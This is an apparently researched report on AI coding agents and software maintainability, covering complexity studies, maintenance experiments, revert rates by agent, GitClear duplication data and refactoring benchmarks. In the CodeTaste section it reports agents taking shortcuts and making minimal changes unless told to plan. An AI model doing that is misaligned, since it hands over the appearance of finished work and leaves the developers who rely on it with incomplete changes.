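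Such discoveries make defect counts harder to interpret. Suppose the shop's developers use AI to search old code and find 60 faults that customers had never noticed. The number of recorded bugs rises by 60, but the software becomes safer once developers fix them. Some of the extra bugs at Faros AI's clients could have appeared this way, as could some of the extra bug fixes at He and colleagues' company. Incident counts are less prone to this problem because an incident means something has already gone wrong for users.

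### Why flat averages can hide severe failures

The two large field studies found no rise in the share of reverts or in bug reports per developer. These results are evidence against the claim that AI has greatly increased the amount of faulty software at ordinary companies, but they may partly reflect which work companies give it. Jellyfish, whose data Chen and Stratton used, noted alongside an early version of their study that code quality didn't seem to be suffering, and that many companies were cautiously giving AI lower-risk work, such as maintenance and old bugs, before important features for customers. If that caution helped keep defects down, the averages would be weaker evidence about what happens when companies give AI their riskiest work.

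A count of reverts or bug reports also gives a misspelt label the same weight as a six-hour outage. Suppose a company has 1,000 minor faults a year, each costing $500, and one severe failure that costs $5 million. After it adopts AI, it has 900 minor faults and two severe failures. The number of faults has fallen by about 10%, but their total cost has risen from $5.5 million to $10.45 million.

A few additional severe failures would be almost invisible in the data. He et al. studied 196,212 pull requests. Ten more disastrous changes, each followed by one revert, would have raised the share of reverts by about 0.005 percentage points. Some failures would not have appeared at all, because engineers can end an outage without a revert, for example by restarting a system. Similarly, an outage that affects a thousand customers may produce a single internal bug report.

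Counting only severe failures solves this problem, but one company has too few of them to show a change reliably. If a company averages two a year and AI doubles the risk, it should expect four. It would still have two or fewer in about 24% of years by chance, and a manager could easily conclude that the risk hadn't changed. RADAR's low incident rate at Meta doesn't settle the question either, because RADAR covers only low-risk changes.

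Near misses are more informative than faults that reach every customer because they happen more often. For example, a company that releases each change to 1% of customers first might catch 100 serious faults a year before they affect everyone. If that number rose to 200 while the company's releases and monitoring stayed the same, chance would be very unlikely to explain the increase. The company could then look for the cause before one of those faults reached all its customers.

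## Whether the code becomes harder to change

Software can keep working for its users while each change to it takes longer than the last. In the online shop, adding a new kind of discount might take a day this year and a week next year, with no increase in outages or bug reports. Researchers have looked for this decline using complexity scores and warnings, as well as direct tests in which a new developer or agent makes the next change. The scores mostly suggest that AI tools do harm, while results from the direct tests are more mixed.

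### Complexity scores after projects adopt AI

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted it, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The study dated each adoption by the first Cursor configuration file in the project's history.

Projects that try a new tool may already be growing faster than others, so comparing them with random projects would be misleading. The researchers estimated each project's chance of adopting Cursor in a given month from its age, its activity in each of the previous six months, and its earlier history. They then matched each adopter with projects in the same programming language that had a similar chance of adopting Cursor but never did. This gave them 1,380 controls for a staggered difference-in-differences estimate.

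In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied the same method to projects where coding agents had opened at least ten pull requests. They analysed 401 projects with no sign of an AI code editor separately from 117 that had used one before adopting agents.

| Measure | Adopted Cursor | Adopted agents, no AI editor | Adopted agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
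| Commits per month | +2.6% (not significant) | +36.3% | +3.1% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +76.6% | −6.3% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | +19.0% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |

Agarwal and colleagues report overall rises of about 18% in warnings and 39% in complexity, each roughly midway between the results for their two groups. These averages may hide differences between projects. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links AI configuration committed to the repository with a smaller decline in quality among the same projects.

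Many of the Cursor projects didn't resemble the work of a well-run team. Half had three or fewer contributors, and half had received 18 or fewer pull requests in their whole history, so regular code review can't have been common. The projects that already used an AI editor were much more active, with a median of 740 pull requests. Of the three groups, they are the closest to the work of an established team, but the evidence about them is the weakest. The 117 projects shared only 73 controls, and the projects' code was already significantly more complex than expected two months before they adopted agents. Agents can't have caused that early difference, and whatever caused it may also explain some of the later rise.

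### How much of the rise is growth

Both studies add up complexity over the whole codebase, so the total rises whenever a project gets bigger. Suppose the shop's software has 100 functions, each with a complexity score of 5, for a total of 500. If the team adds 40 functions with the same score for new features, the total rises by 40% to 700, although no function is harder to follow than before.

To separate growth from other causes, the Cursor researchers fitted a second model that allows for codebase size and the previous month's score. In this model, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, and complexity was about 9% higher than in comparable projects without Cursor. A codebase that was 10% larger had about 8.5% more complexity. At that rate, growth and the extra 9% would account for the whole 41.6% if a project ended up about 36% larger than it would otherwise have been. That is plausible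 for a small, young project.

The 9% probably underestimates the added complexity. It is the effect within a month, given the previous month's complexity, so the lasting effect will be larger if complexity carries over from month to month. He and colleagues also list lines of code among the controls in their main model. If that control worked as intended, the 41.6% already excludes growth in code size, and the second model must have removed something else as well. Their conclusion that faster coding accounts for much of the added debt is reasonable, but its exact share is uncertain.

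Measuring problems per line of code can mislead in the opposite direction. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) examined Java projects for architectural smells, which are signs of poor structure across several parts of a system. After projects adopted agents, their code grew 12.8% faster than the controls' code, while the number of smells stayed about the same. Smells per line therefore fell by 6.7%. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that anyone repaired anything, because adding clean code lowers the ratio even if all the old smells remain.

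A team can avoid both distortions by comparing the same functions before and after each change. In the shop, the rise in the price function's score from 5 to 12 would be the useful warning, regardless of how the total changed.

### The speed gain that faded

In their first month with Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected. After two months, the gain had disappeared. The researchers suggest that complexity and warnings slowed later work. In their model, greater complexity and more warnings in one month are linked to fewer lines added in the next.

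But that link is too weak to explain the whole loss. At the estimated rate, a 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added the following month by about 22%. Complexity would have to reach more than four times its original level to cancel the boost from Cursor. The researchers think many developers also grew frustrated with the tool and used it less. The projects produced more code in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration, and so were presumably still using it.

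Lines added are also a poor measure of how easy code is to change. A developer who solves a problem in five lines instead of fifty adds less code but makes it easier for the next developer to change.

Extra code may also create work for people who didn't write it. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied Microsoft's open-source projects after GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. The preview officially supported only some programming languages, so they compared projects in those languages with projects in others. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits of their own.

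Pull requests also needed 2.4% more rework before they met the projects' standards. That increase is small, and reviewers could improve the drafts before merging. The fall in core developers' own work is more worrying for later maintenance, because they know the system best and the large changes that keep it easy to work on usually require that knowledge. The study covers an early autocomplete tool and projects that accept code from strangers, but a company could see the same shift if its junior developers produce much more code and a few senior colleagues have to check it all.

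### When another developer takes over the code

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested directly whether AI-assisted code is harder for people to change. The 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, worked on a small and deliberately messy Java application for finding recipes. In the first phase, developers added a filter for total cooking time, either with AI tools or without. In the second, the researchers randomly gave each new participant one of the finished solutions and asked for a filter by cost per serving. Nobody in the second phase could use AI. Their 75 valid solutions gave these results:

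| Result of the second phase | Built on AI-assisted code | Built on code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth (1–10, higher is better) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Average self-rated productivity (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. CodeHealth is a maintainability score from CodeScene, the company where Borg works.

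The experiment found no sign that AI-assisted code was much harder to extend, but it could easily have missed a moderate penalty. The second phase had 75 participants instead of the planned 128, so a difference had to be at least about 0.65 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In a separate analysis, the researchers estimated that developers worked about 12% faster on AI-assisted code from habitual AI users, with a plausible range from 45% faster to 32% slower. The experiment might therefore not have detected a 25% slowdown, which, if it affected every later change, would soon cancel out the 30.7% of time that AI saved in the first phase.

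The first phase also wasn't randomised. Developers chose whether to work with AI, and those who did included more Java beginners, which might have made their code worse. Borg and colleagues adjusted for Java skill in the separate analysis, where the first developer's skill appeared to matter more than whether that developer had used AI.

Some of the first-phase solutions suggest a risk that AI users will add very large amounts of code, which averages can hide. The median AI user added 123 lines, fewer than the 166 added by the median developer without AI. But four AI users each added more than 2,000 lines, at least doubling the size of the application, and one of them added 10,788. Nobody without AI added more than 660. The two largest solutions also had the highest CodeHealth scores. The score is an average over files, so adding many tidy files raises it, even though a developer must still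 search through them all to find the right place for a change.

The second phase also produced a possible sign of harm. Developers who extended AI-assisted code made an already complex method worse in 55% of solutions, compared with 31% in the other group. But they also removed such methods more often, in 20% of solutions compared with 9%. The application was too small, and the experiment too short, to show whether such changes would build up. Most participants used autocomplete or chat tools from late 2024, and nobody gave the whole first task to an autonomous agent.

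### When another agent takes over the code

Agents now make many of the later changes too. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) introduced CodeThread, a method for comparing how well agents build on agent-written and human-written code. They started with 1,377 real programming tasks, each with tests. For each task, they removed the bodies of certain functions from the project and had an agent write new ones. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the project's existing tests and did not already solve the task. An agent using the same model then attempted the task twice, once on the agent's version and once on the human original.

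The researchers tested four models on four sets of tasks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, agents solved fewer tasks when they built on agent-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, from 45.2% to 32.0%, for GLM 4.7 on tasks from professional codebases. Agents did better on agent-written code in three combinations, although one of these gains was a single extra task out of 16. The average drop was about 8 points for refactoring tasks and 4 points for bug fixes.

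The human-written version was not always better. In the 454 cases where an agent succeeded on only one version, that version was the human-written one 64% of the time and the agent-written one 36% of the time.

Patel and colleagues then looked for features that predicted which version would lead to success. Cognitive complexity, the length of the first solution and other standard measures did not predict this, but a change in how the agent's version checked its input or handled errors did. Such a change multiplied by 1.83 the odds that only the human-written version would lead to success. Odds of 60 to 40, for example, would become about 73 to 27.

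The shop could run into the same problem. Suppose its original code stops with an error when an item has no price, while the agent's version returns an empty value. No existing test covers an item without a price, so both versions pass. The next task is to catch these errors and send the orders to a member of staff. The agent's version produces no error, so the new code never runs and the orders go through unchecked. Harding made a similar complaint about code that never reports an error. The two versions may be equally short and readable, so a complexity score would not show the difference.

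A language model that examined the failing tests traced only about a fifth of them to altered input checks or error handling, and most of the rest remain unexplained. The comparison may also favour human code. Developers wrote the later tests with the original version in mind, so a test could require a particular kind of error even if the agent's choice was equally sensible. No people attempted the second task, so the results may not apply to human maintainers.

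In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, another paired test, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent carry out each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The agent did worse when it built on its own changes, mainly because they had left tests failing and to a lesser extent because the code was harder to maintain.

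CodeThread could not detect the problem that Pan and colleagues found, because it excluded code that failed the project's existing tests. A well-run team wouldn't merge such code, so it should avoid most of that problem. But an agent could still change behaviour that no test covers, as happened in CodeThread. To reduce that risk, the team can write tests for missing, malformed and extreme inputs before it lets an agent rewrite old code.

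The CodeThread results also weaken part of the case for replacing human review. If agents could cope with any code, its readability for people would matter little. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents' work on cleaner and messier versions of the same programs. The agents finished as many of the 33 tasks in both versions, but left a smaller "footprint" when the code was cleaner. Clean code seems to help agents as well as people, at least a little.

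### What happens to different agents' code after merging

The Cursor study and CodeThread largely treat AI-written code as a single category. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared five agents with one another and with people, using 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. The human pull requests came from projects that also received agents' work. Kraishan looked for reverts in the 90 days after each merge.

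| Author | Merged pull requests followed by a revert | Median lines changed per pull request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 495 |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 96 |
| People | 11.5% | 52 |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 76 |
| Devin | 14.5% | 61 |

Only Codex and Devin had revert rates that differed significantly from people's, with Codex's lower and Devin's higher. Pooling the agents would give a revert rate of about 8% and make their work look safer than people's, but that figure would mostly reflect Codex, which produced about three quarters of the merged agent pull requests in the comparison.

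These differences don't necessarily reflect the quality of the tools. Developers choose which tasks to give each agent, and Codex users may have chosen easier ones. Kraishan also counted any revert that touched the file a pull request had changed most, so some of those reverts may have undone somebody else's change, especially in frequently changed files. All five products have changed a great deal since July 2025, so the ranking is out of date, but the warning against treating all agents alike still applies.

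Kraishan measured churn as the number of later commits to a file divided by the size of the original pull request. The median was 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. This tenfold gap largely reflects the size of the pull requests, since Claude Code's were almost ten times as large. At the median sizes, both figures correspond to between two and three later commits.

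Other studies differ on how often agents' code needs repair after merging. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found a 46% higher rate of corrective maintenance for agents' code than for people's, and a 45% higher rate of bug fixing. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that developers changed agent-written files less often than human-written ones, and that updates to the human-written files were more often bug fixes. Its researchers caution that people may leave a file alone because few people use it or because it is hard to understand. People also did about 83% of the maintenance on the agents' files, so any difficulty in changing that code fell mostly on them.

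Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the projects each study compares. If people mostly use agents in young projects that rewrite everything quickly, agents' code will look short-lived whatever its quality. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) warns that these differences can be larger than the effect under study. It also points out that a single commit often changes many lines, so a study that treats each line as independent evidence will make its results look much more certain than they are.

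### Why scores and direct tests disagree

Complex code is a problem only when somebody has to work with it. If an agent writes a tangled program that produces one annual report and nobody edits it, the shop's total complexity score rises with almost no effect on later work. Equally tangled code in the price calculation would make every new discount slower to add. The total score counts both the same way, while a direct test measures only the code that the next change involves.

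Scores also miss some of what makes a change difficult. They can't show that the refund code depends on the order of the discounts, or that an agent has replaced an error with an empty value. A developer who doesn't know this can break the shop by editing a short, clear function. This may be why standard measures failed to predict trouble in CodeThread.

Direct tests have the opposite weakness, because they cover only one or two changes. If each change made the next one take 5% longer, the slowdown would be almost impossible to detect in an experiment like Borg and colleagues', but the fiftieth change would take about 11 times as long as the first (1.05⁴⁹ ≈ 10.9). The studies of Cursor and agents followed whole projects for months, so they had a better chance of detecting a gradual build-up. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), Coppola, Esposito and colleagues plan to follow agents'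 and people's fixes across successive releases, but they will again rely on scores.

For a well-run team, direct tests deserve more weight than the scores because they measure the difficulty the team cares about. The scores still matter because the direct evidence is thin, and because complexity rose about as much in the more established projects that already used an AI editor as in the Cursor projects. The estimate for the established projects is less reliable, though. If a function that developers often edit becomes much more complex, a reviewer has good reason to ask whether a simpler version would do the same job.

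A team can also test its own code directly by keeping copies of the codebase from January and July and giving the same model the same new tasks on both, such as adding gift wrapping to an order. If the model solves fewer tasks on the July copy, or breaks more existing features, the code has probably become harder for agents to change. The team would need a few dozen tasks and several attempts at each to separate a real decline from chance. Tracking how long changes take won't work well, because new models may speed up the work while the code gets worse. To find out whether the code has also become harder for people to change, the team could have developers who don't know that part of the system try some of the same tasks.

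## Whether teams still refactor and reuse code

Adding a new kind of discount to a shop's software is faster if the code calculates prices in one place rather than five. Teams keep such rules in one place by reusing existing functions and refactoring. GitClear has published a series of reports that describe both practices declining as AI tools spread. Its figures show a large change in how developers edit code, but they are weaker evidence that AI caused the change or that teams have stopped refactoring.

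### Why copying is cheap now and expensive later

Suppose the shop's checkout contains a 12-line function that calculates the final price of an order, and a developer needs the same price on invoices. An agent can copy the function into the invoice code in seconds. This can't break the checkout, because the checkout code stays the same.

Duplicated code causes problems when the rule it implements changes and a developer misses a copy, as in the earlier example of the three discount functions. The risk grows with each copy. A developer with a 95% chance of finding each of five copies has a 77% chance of finding them all (0.95⁵).

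The alternative is to move the function to a shared file and have both the checkout and the invoice code call it. This is refactoring, because it reorganizes the code without changing what it does. It takes longer than copying, since the developer has to find the old function and retest the checkout, but the developer can then make the next change to the rule in one place. Copying is sometimes right, for instance when two rules happen to match now but will soon differ.

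### How GitClear counts changed lines

Harding and Kloster (2024), in *Coding on Copilot*, set out the definitions behind GitClear's figures. A line counts as:

- **added** if it is new and not a small edit of an existing line;
- **moved** if a developer cuts it from one place and pastes it, unchanged, into another file or function;
- **copied** if the same line appears in several files or functions within one commit.

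Other categories cover deleted lines, small updates, and find-and-replace edits. Churn is a separate label for lines that someone reverts or substantially revises within two weeks, so a line can count as both added and churned.

In the shop, moving the price function to a shared file counts as 12 moved lines. Copying last year's function into the invoice code apparently counts as 12 added lines rather than copied ones, because the original isn't part of the same commit. Harding and Kloster acknowledge this gap and suggest the true amount of copying might be double what they measured. If the function is already in a shared file, the developer reuses it by adding one line that calls it, and no lines are moved. The number of moved lines therefore reflects the work of making code reusable, but not later reuse.

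### The trend from 2020 to 2026

The first four columns of figures below come from Harding and Kloster, who analysed 153 million changed lines. The last two come from LeadDev's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI*, a slide deck that includes GitClear's later data.

| Share of changed lines | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2022 (later data) | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 39.2% | 39.5% | 41.0% | 42.3% | 40.9% | 44.3% |
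| Moved | 25.0% | 24.8% | 20.5% | 16.9% | 20.6% | 6.9% |
| Copied | 8.3% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.5% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| Churned | 3.3% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% |

The 2024 report projected that churn would reach 7.1% that year. It was still only 5.1% in 2025. However, the later data gives a lower figure for 2022 than the earlier data did, which suggests that GitClear changed its sample or method.

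GitClear's latest study covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev, moved code is down 70% and duplicated blocks of at least five lines are up 81%. Changes to code untouched for more than a year, which GitClear calls legacy refactoring, have fallen 74% since 2023. New commits also call other functions 35% less often. This is a more direct measure of reuse than moved lines, and it fell half as much.

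Some of the trends have slowed. Harding told LeadDev it was encouraging that duplication "didn't increase as much and churn only somewhat". The 2025 slides had already reported an 80% rise in duplication.

In 2025, LeadDev reported that duplicated blocks of five or more lines had become ten times as common in two years, a much larger increase than the later 81%. If both figures measured the same thing from a similar baseline, duplication would have fallen by about four fifths since 2024. GitClear reports no such fall, so the definition, sample or baseline has probably changed, and the two figures are not a reliable basis for a single trend.

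### How much the trend can prove

Developers seem to have moved less code relative to their other editing. More new code alone can't explain the falling share of moved lines, because it would also have reduced the shares of deleted and updated lines. Between 2022 and 2025, deleted lines rose from 19.9% to 21.5% of changes, and updated lines rose from 5.2% to 6.1%.

It is less clear whether AI caused this. The share of moved lines fell by about 17% in each of 2022 and 2023. To calculate the correlation between Copilot use and churn, Harding and Kloster assumed that Copilot's prevalence rose from zero to 5–10% in 2022 and then to 30% in 2023. On those assumptions, use grew at least twice as much in the second year, yet moved lines fell no faster. They found a correlation of 0.98, but they used at most four yearly figures, and almost any two things that rise together over four years will be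 strongly correlated.

It is similarly unclear whether AI explains the fall in the 2026 study. LeadDev reports that AI-assisted commits make up a quarter of the total. Even if those commits moved no code, they would have to contain 70% of all changed lines to explain a 70% fall while everyone else worked as before. AI-assisted work could reach that share, because agents' commits can be large and developers often use AI without leaving a trace. But people may also be moving less code when they work without AI. Technology companies laid off many developers in these years, and a smaller team under pressure to release features is likely to postpone clean-ups. GitClear's mix of customers may have changed too. Young companies have little code more than a year old, so adding them to the sample would reduce measured legacy refactoring even if no team neglected its old code.

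Counting moved lines also misses most kinds of refactoring. Renaming a variable or changing its type moves nothing, and these are among the most common refactorings. If a developer adapts a function while moving it, some of its lines will be counted as deleted and added, or as updated.

GitClear sells tools that measure all this, and its 2024 report recommends such tools to managers. The company has also published findings that favour AI users, most notably in January 2026.

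### Heavy users of AI compared with non-users

*AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) used records from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code to sort developers at commercial companies by how much they used AI each week. The data cover 2,172 developer-weeks in late 2025. "Durable code" is GitClear's own score for substantial, lasting changes.

| Per week | Non-users | Regular users | Ratio given or implied |
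|---|---|---|---|
| Durable code (score) | 221 | 938 | 4.2 |
| Commits | 4.3 | 22.5 | 5.2 |
| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 9.4 |
| Time colleagues spend on review | 133 min | 416 min | 3.1 |

Regular users also copied 4.1 times as many lines, so they duplicated no more code relative to their output than non-users did. This counts against the view that AI explains the rise in duplication, since heavy users should show it most clearly. Harding's explanation is that the heaviest users in 2025 were senior developers who removed duplicates before anyone else saw them. He predicted that duplication would become more noticeable among moderate users by the end of 2026, as less experienced developers took up the tools.

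Seniority also helps explain the gap in output. Regular users made nearly three times as many commits as a typical developer, which Harding considers most consistent with senior staff. Startups adopt AI early, and the median startup developer produces 89% more durable code than the median developer at a large company. If every regular user worked at a startup and every non-user at a large company, that difference alone would reduce the fourfold gap to about twofold (4.2 ÷ 1.89 ≈ 2.2). Developers may also use AI most in weeks when they have few meetings and a lot to build.

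Comparing developers with themselves removes much of this confounding. Regular users produced only about 25% more than they had in the same week a year earlier. That comparison covers output but not churn, so the ninefold gap in churn still mixes the effect of the tools with differences between people and companies. For example, a startup that often changes its product plans will rewrite a lot of recent code with or without AI.

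GitClear has also changed how it interprets churn. In 2024 it described churned code as incomplete or wrong when first written. By 2026, Harding thought some churn came from senior developers polishing AI drafts before review. If a developer accepts a rough draft on Monday and consolidates it on Wednesday, the churn is a sign of refactoring.

### Redundant code that line counts miss

An agent that doesn't know about the shop's price function may write a new one with different variable names and structure. Because no line is identical, a tool that looks for repeated lines misses the duplicate. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of duplicate in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source framework for building AI agents.

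They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions that do similar things get similar lists. They compared every new function with every function already in the project and gave each pull request the score of its closest match:

score = the highest similarity between any new function and any existing one.

Functions that were only moved or renamed didn't count as new. The average score was 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for people's.

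The gap is consistent with agents reusing less code, but the scoring method could account for part of it. A pull request with more new functions has more chances of a close match. If each new function had a 10% chance of one, a pull request with five would have a 41% chance. Huang and colleagues don't adjust for this. They also studied redundancy in only one project. In addition, two functions can look alike because they call the same outside service.

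Across 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects, reviewers' comments were, if anything, less angry about AI agents' code than about people's. The researchers suspect that reviewers are less careful with code that looks plausible. However, they measured only the tone of comments, so reviewers may still have asked for duplicate code to be removed.

Evidence from older projects is more reassuring. Sahraoui (2026), in *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, compared 50 long-lived Java and Python projects before language models, during the years when developers might have used them, and after agents appeared. Quality stayed largely stable, and the density of signs of poor structure was lower in the period with agents. Growth alone can lower this density, but the projects generally grew more slowly in that period, so growth is a less likely explanation. The study has no comparison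 group of projects without AI, and its similarity scores do not count duplicated functions. Still, long-lived projects are more like the work of established teams than the small projects in many other studies are.

### What agents do when they refactor

Agents still refactor often when they write code. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 26.1% of 14,998 commits by agents in 1,613 Java projects explicitly aimed to refactor. It cites another study in which agents refactored more often than people, at 24.9% compared with 14.9%.

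But agents seldom refactor to remove duplication. Horikawa and colleagues had a language model classify the purpose of each refactoring commit and compared the results with an older survey of Microsoft developers.

| Purpose of refactoring | Agents' commits | Microsoft developers |
|---|---|---|
| Easier maintenance | 52.5% | 11.7% |
| Readability | 28.1% | 25.7% |
| Reuse | 4.6% | 12.9% |
| Removing duplication | 1.1% | 13.7% |

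Some of the difference comes from comparing commits with survey answers. When the researchers checked the labels, they found that "maintenance" was a catch-all, so it probably includes some commits that removed duplicates. But it would have to include a great many of them to explain the gap between 1.1% and 13.7%.

Agents and people differed less in the individual edits they made. Changes to the outward form of classes and functions were the largest group for both, while renaming a variable made up 7.6% of agents' refactorings and 3.3% of people's. The kinds most likely to produce moved lines and reusable code are moving a class, which made up 5.3% of agents' refactorings, and extracting a function from existing code, which made up 3.0%.

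The agents' refactorings improved code structure only slightly. Those that changed both a function's interface and its contents shortened the affected classes by a median of about 15 lines, but the median change in signs of poor design was zero. People don't reliably do better. Horikawa and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 10% of human refactorings removed signs of poor design and more than 30% introduced new ones. About 89% of the agents' commits came from 2025 versions of OpenAI's Codex, so newer agents may behave differently.

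Their study records what agents did on tasks that developers chose, so it can't show whether the agents overlooked duplication or weren't asked to remove it. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities using 100 large refactorings that people had made in open-source projects. One version of each task gave the agent a detailed description, averaging about 1,900 characters, while the other gave it only an area to improve, in about 38 characters. The score reflected both whether the tests still passed and how fully the agent had replaced the old code patterns with the ones the developers chose.

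The best agent scored 69.6% with detailed instructions, but no agent reached 8% when told only which area to improve and not asked to plan first. Asking agents to propose a plan before editing helped, and choosing the proposal closest to the developers' solution raised the best score to 20.6%. The low scores are partly due to the test, because an agent that made a different but equally sensible improvement would score badly. But Thillen and colleagues also found that agents tended to take shortcuts and make minimal changes unless told to plan.

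### Clean-ups that have become affordable

Supporters of AI tools can point to work that teams would otherwise never have done. Suppose a clean-up takes ten days and then saves the team half a day a month. The team recovers the time it spent after 20 months, by which point it may have replaced the code. If agents halve the time the clean-up takes, the team recovers it after ten months. For this reason, Willison advises teams to give agents the simple but slow repairs they put off, and Meta's automated changes already include removing unused code.

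*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Nikolov and colleagues, 2025) describes 39 migrations that three developers carried out in twelve months with help from a language model. In a migration, developers replace one way of doing something throughout a codebase. A program found the places that might need changing, and the model helped to edit them. The developers submitted 595 changes containing 93,574 edits, and the model generated 69% of the edits. The developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier migrations done by hand.

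That estimate comes from three people comparing the work with past projects, not from a trial. But according to *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025), Google counts the use of AI as a success only if it saves at least half the time for the whole job, including finding the code, reviewing the changes and releasing them. People review the model's changes as they would any others and add missing tests, so the savings don't depend on dropping review.

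Large refactorings that require more judgement are harder for agents. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 170 precisely described refactorings that changed an average of 11.5 files each. The best model completed 41.2% of them, and failed attempts typically changed too few files. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that models did worse as refactorings grew, except for a small improvement on the largest tasks, many of which were mass renames. Models released since these tests will probably do better.

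Incomplete changes are a particular problem for reuse. If an agent creates a shared price function but leaves the refund code on its old version, the shop has one more version of the rule than before. An agent that misses files during a refactoring may also miss copies when a rule changes, which undermines the argument that duplication no longer matters because an agent can update every copy.

### A habit that teams now have to ask for

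The studies of agents suggest that refactoring for reuse still happens, but no longer by default. Someone who wrote the shop's invoice code by hand had a reason to look for an existing price function, because reusing it saved typing. An agent removes that reason, and *CodeTaste* suggests that an agent often won't find the right consolidation when given a vague request to improve the code. It is much more likely to succeed if a developer tells it to use one price function for checkout, invoices and refunds, and to delete the other versions.

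The developer should also ask for the clean-up as a separate pull request. Horikawa and colleagues found that 36.6% of agents' refactorings were in commits that didn't mention refactoring. A reviewer of such a commit has to work out which edits are meant to change behaviour.

Someone still has to know that duplicates exist before asking to have them consolidated, and people are less likely to know as they read less of the code. A team could search for similar functions each month, as Huang and colleagues did for crewAI, and have someone who knows the business rules decide which matches to merge.

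## What separates teams that gain from teams that lose

Some teams keep a file of instructions with their code that agents read at the start of each session. Developers can write a rule there once, such as to reuse an existing price function, instead of repeating it in every request. *A Few Pages of Markdown*, a study by researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere, compared projects with and without these files. After teams started using agents, code complexity rose about half as much in the projects with the files, but it is much less clear that the files caused the difference.

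### Four levels of committed configuration

The researchers' scale, RAMP (Repository AI Maturity Profile), sorts projects by their committed AI configuration, meaning the files stored with the code that give AI tools the project's rules, standards and procedures.

| Level | What the project has committed | What it might look like in the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing that configures AI tools | Each session starts with no knowledge of the shop |
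| 2 | Rules for agents, tool settings, design documents or coding standards | "Never let a price fall below zero" |
| 3 | Named agents with set roles, stored commands or how-to guides | A stored procedure for adding a new kind of discount |
| 4 | Workflows that pass work between several agents, or logs of their runs | One agent writes the discount code, another tests it and a third reviews it |

A project's level is the highest for which it has at least one file, so a single line of rules puts a project at Level 2, just as a carefully maintained set of standards does.

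A program assigns the levels. It looks for file names used by 12 AI tools, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. If a file's name doesn't show its purpose, the program compares the contents with written descriptions of nine kinds of file and picks the closest. To check the program, three people labelled 195 files from 35 projects without seeing its answers. The program matched their labels on 82% of the files it could be scored on, and their labels gave the same level for 34 of the 35 projects.

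The researchers developed the scale using 441 private repositories from 27 companies. Two thirds of the repositories were at Level 1, a quarter at Level 2 and 9% at Level 3. After the first commit, 74% of the configuration files never changed.

### Complexity rose in both groups

The researchers then applied the scale to the open-source projects in which Agarwal and colleagues had found that complexity rose by an average of 39% after the projects adopted agents. They could classify 509 of these projects, and 236 of those had no configuration. Their main comparison covers the 396 projects where agents were the first AI tool. Only 22 of the projects that had already used an AI editor had no configuration, too few for a separate estimate.

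| Change after adopting agents | No configuration (214 projects) | Some configuration (182 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Duplicated share of lines | +15.4% | +14.2% |
| Commits per month | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines added per month | +48.1% | +68.7% |

The estimates suggest that configured projects added more code, so faster growth elsewhere is an unlikely reason for their smaller rise in complexity.

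The difference in complexity between the two groups is less certain than it appears, because both estimates have wide margins of error and the researchers report no test of the difference. Agents multiplied complexity by 1.527 in the unconfigured projects and by 1.267 in the configured ones, a ratio of about 1.21. A rough calculation from the reported standard errors, treating the two estimates as independent, gives a 95% range of 0.91 to 1.59 for that ratio, which includes 1, or no difference. The true range is probably narrower because the groups share control projects. The evidence for a gap in warnings is weaker still, since the unconfigured projects already had more warnings than expected before they adopted agents.

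Across all 509 projects, more configuration did go with less added complexity. Complexity rose 54% at Level 1 and 40% at Level 2, with no significant rise at Levels 3 and 4. But Levels 3 and 4 contain only 63 projects in total, so a substantial increase there could easily have gone undetected.

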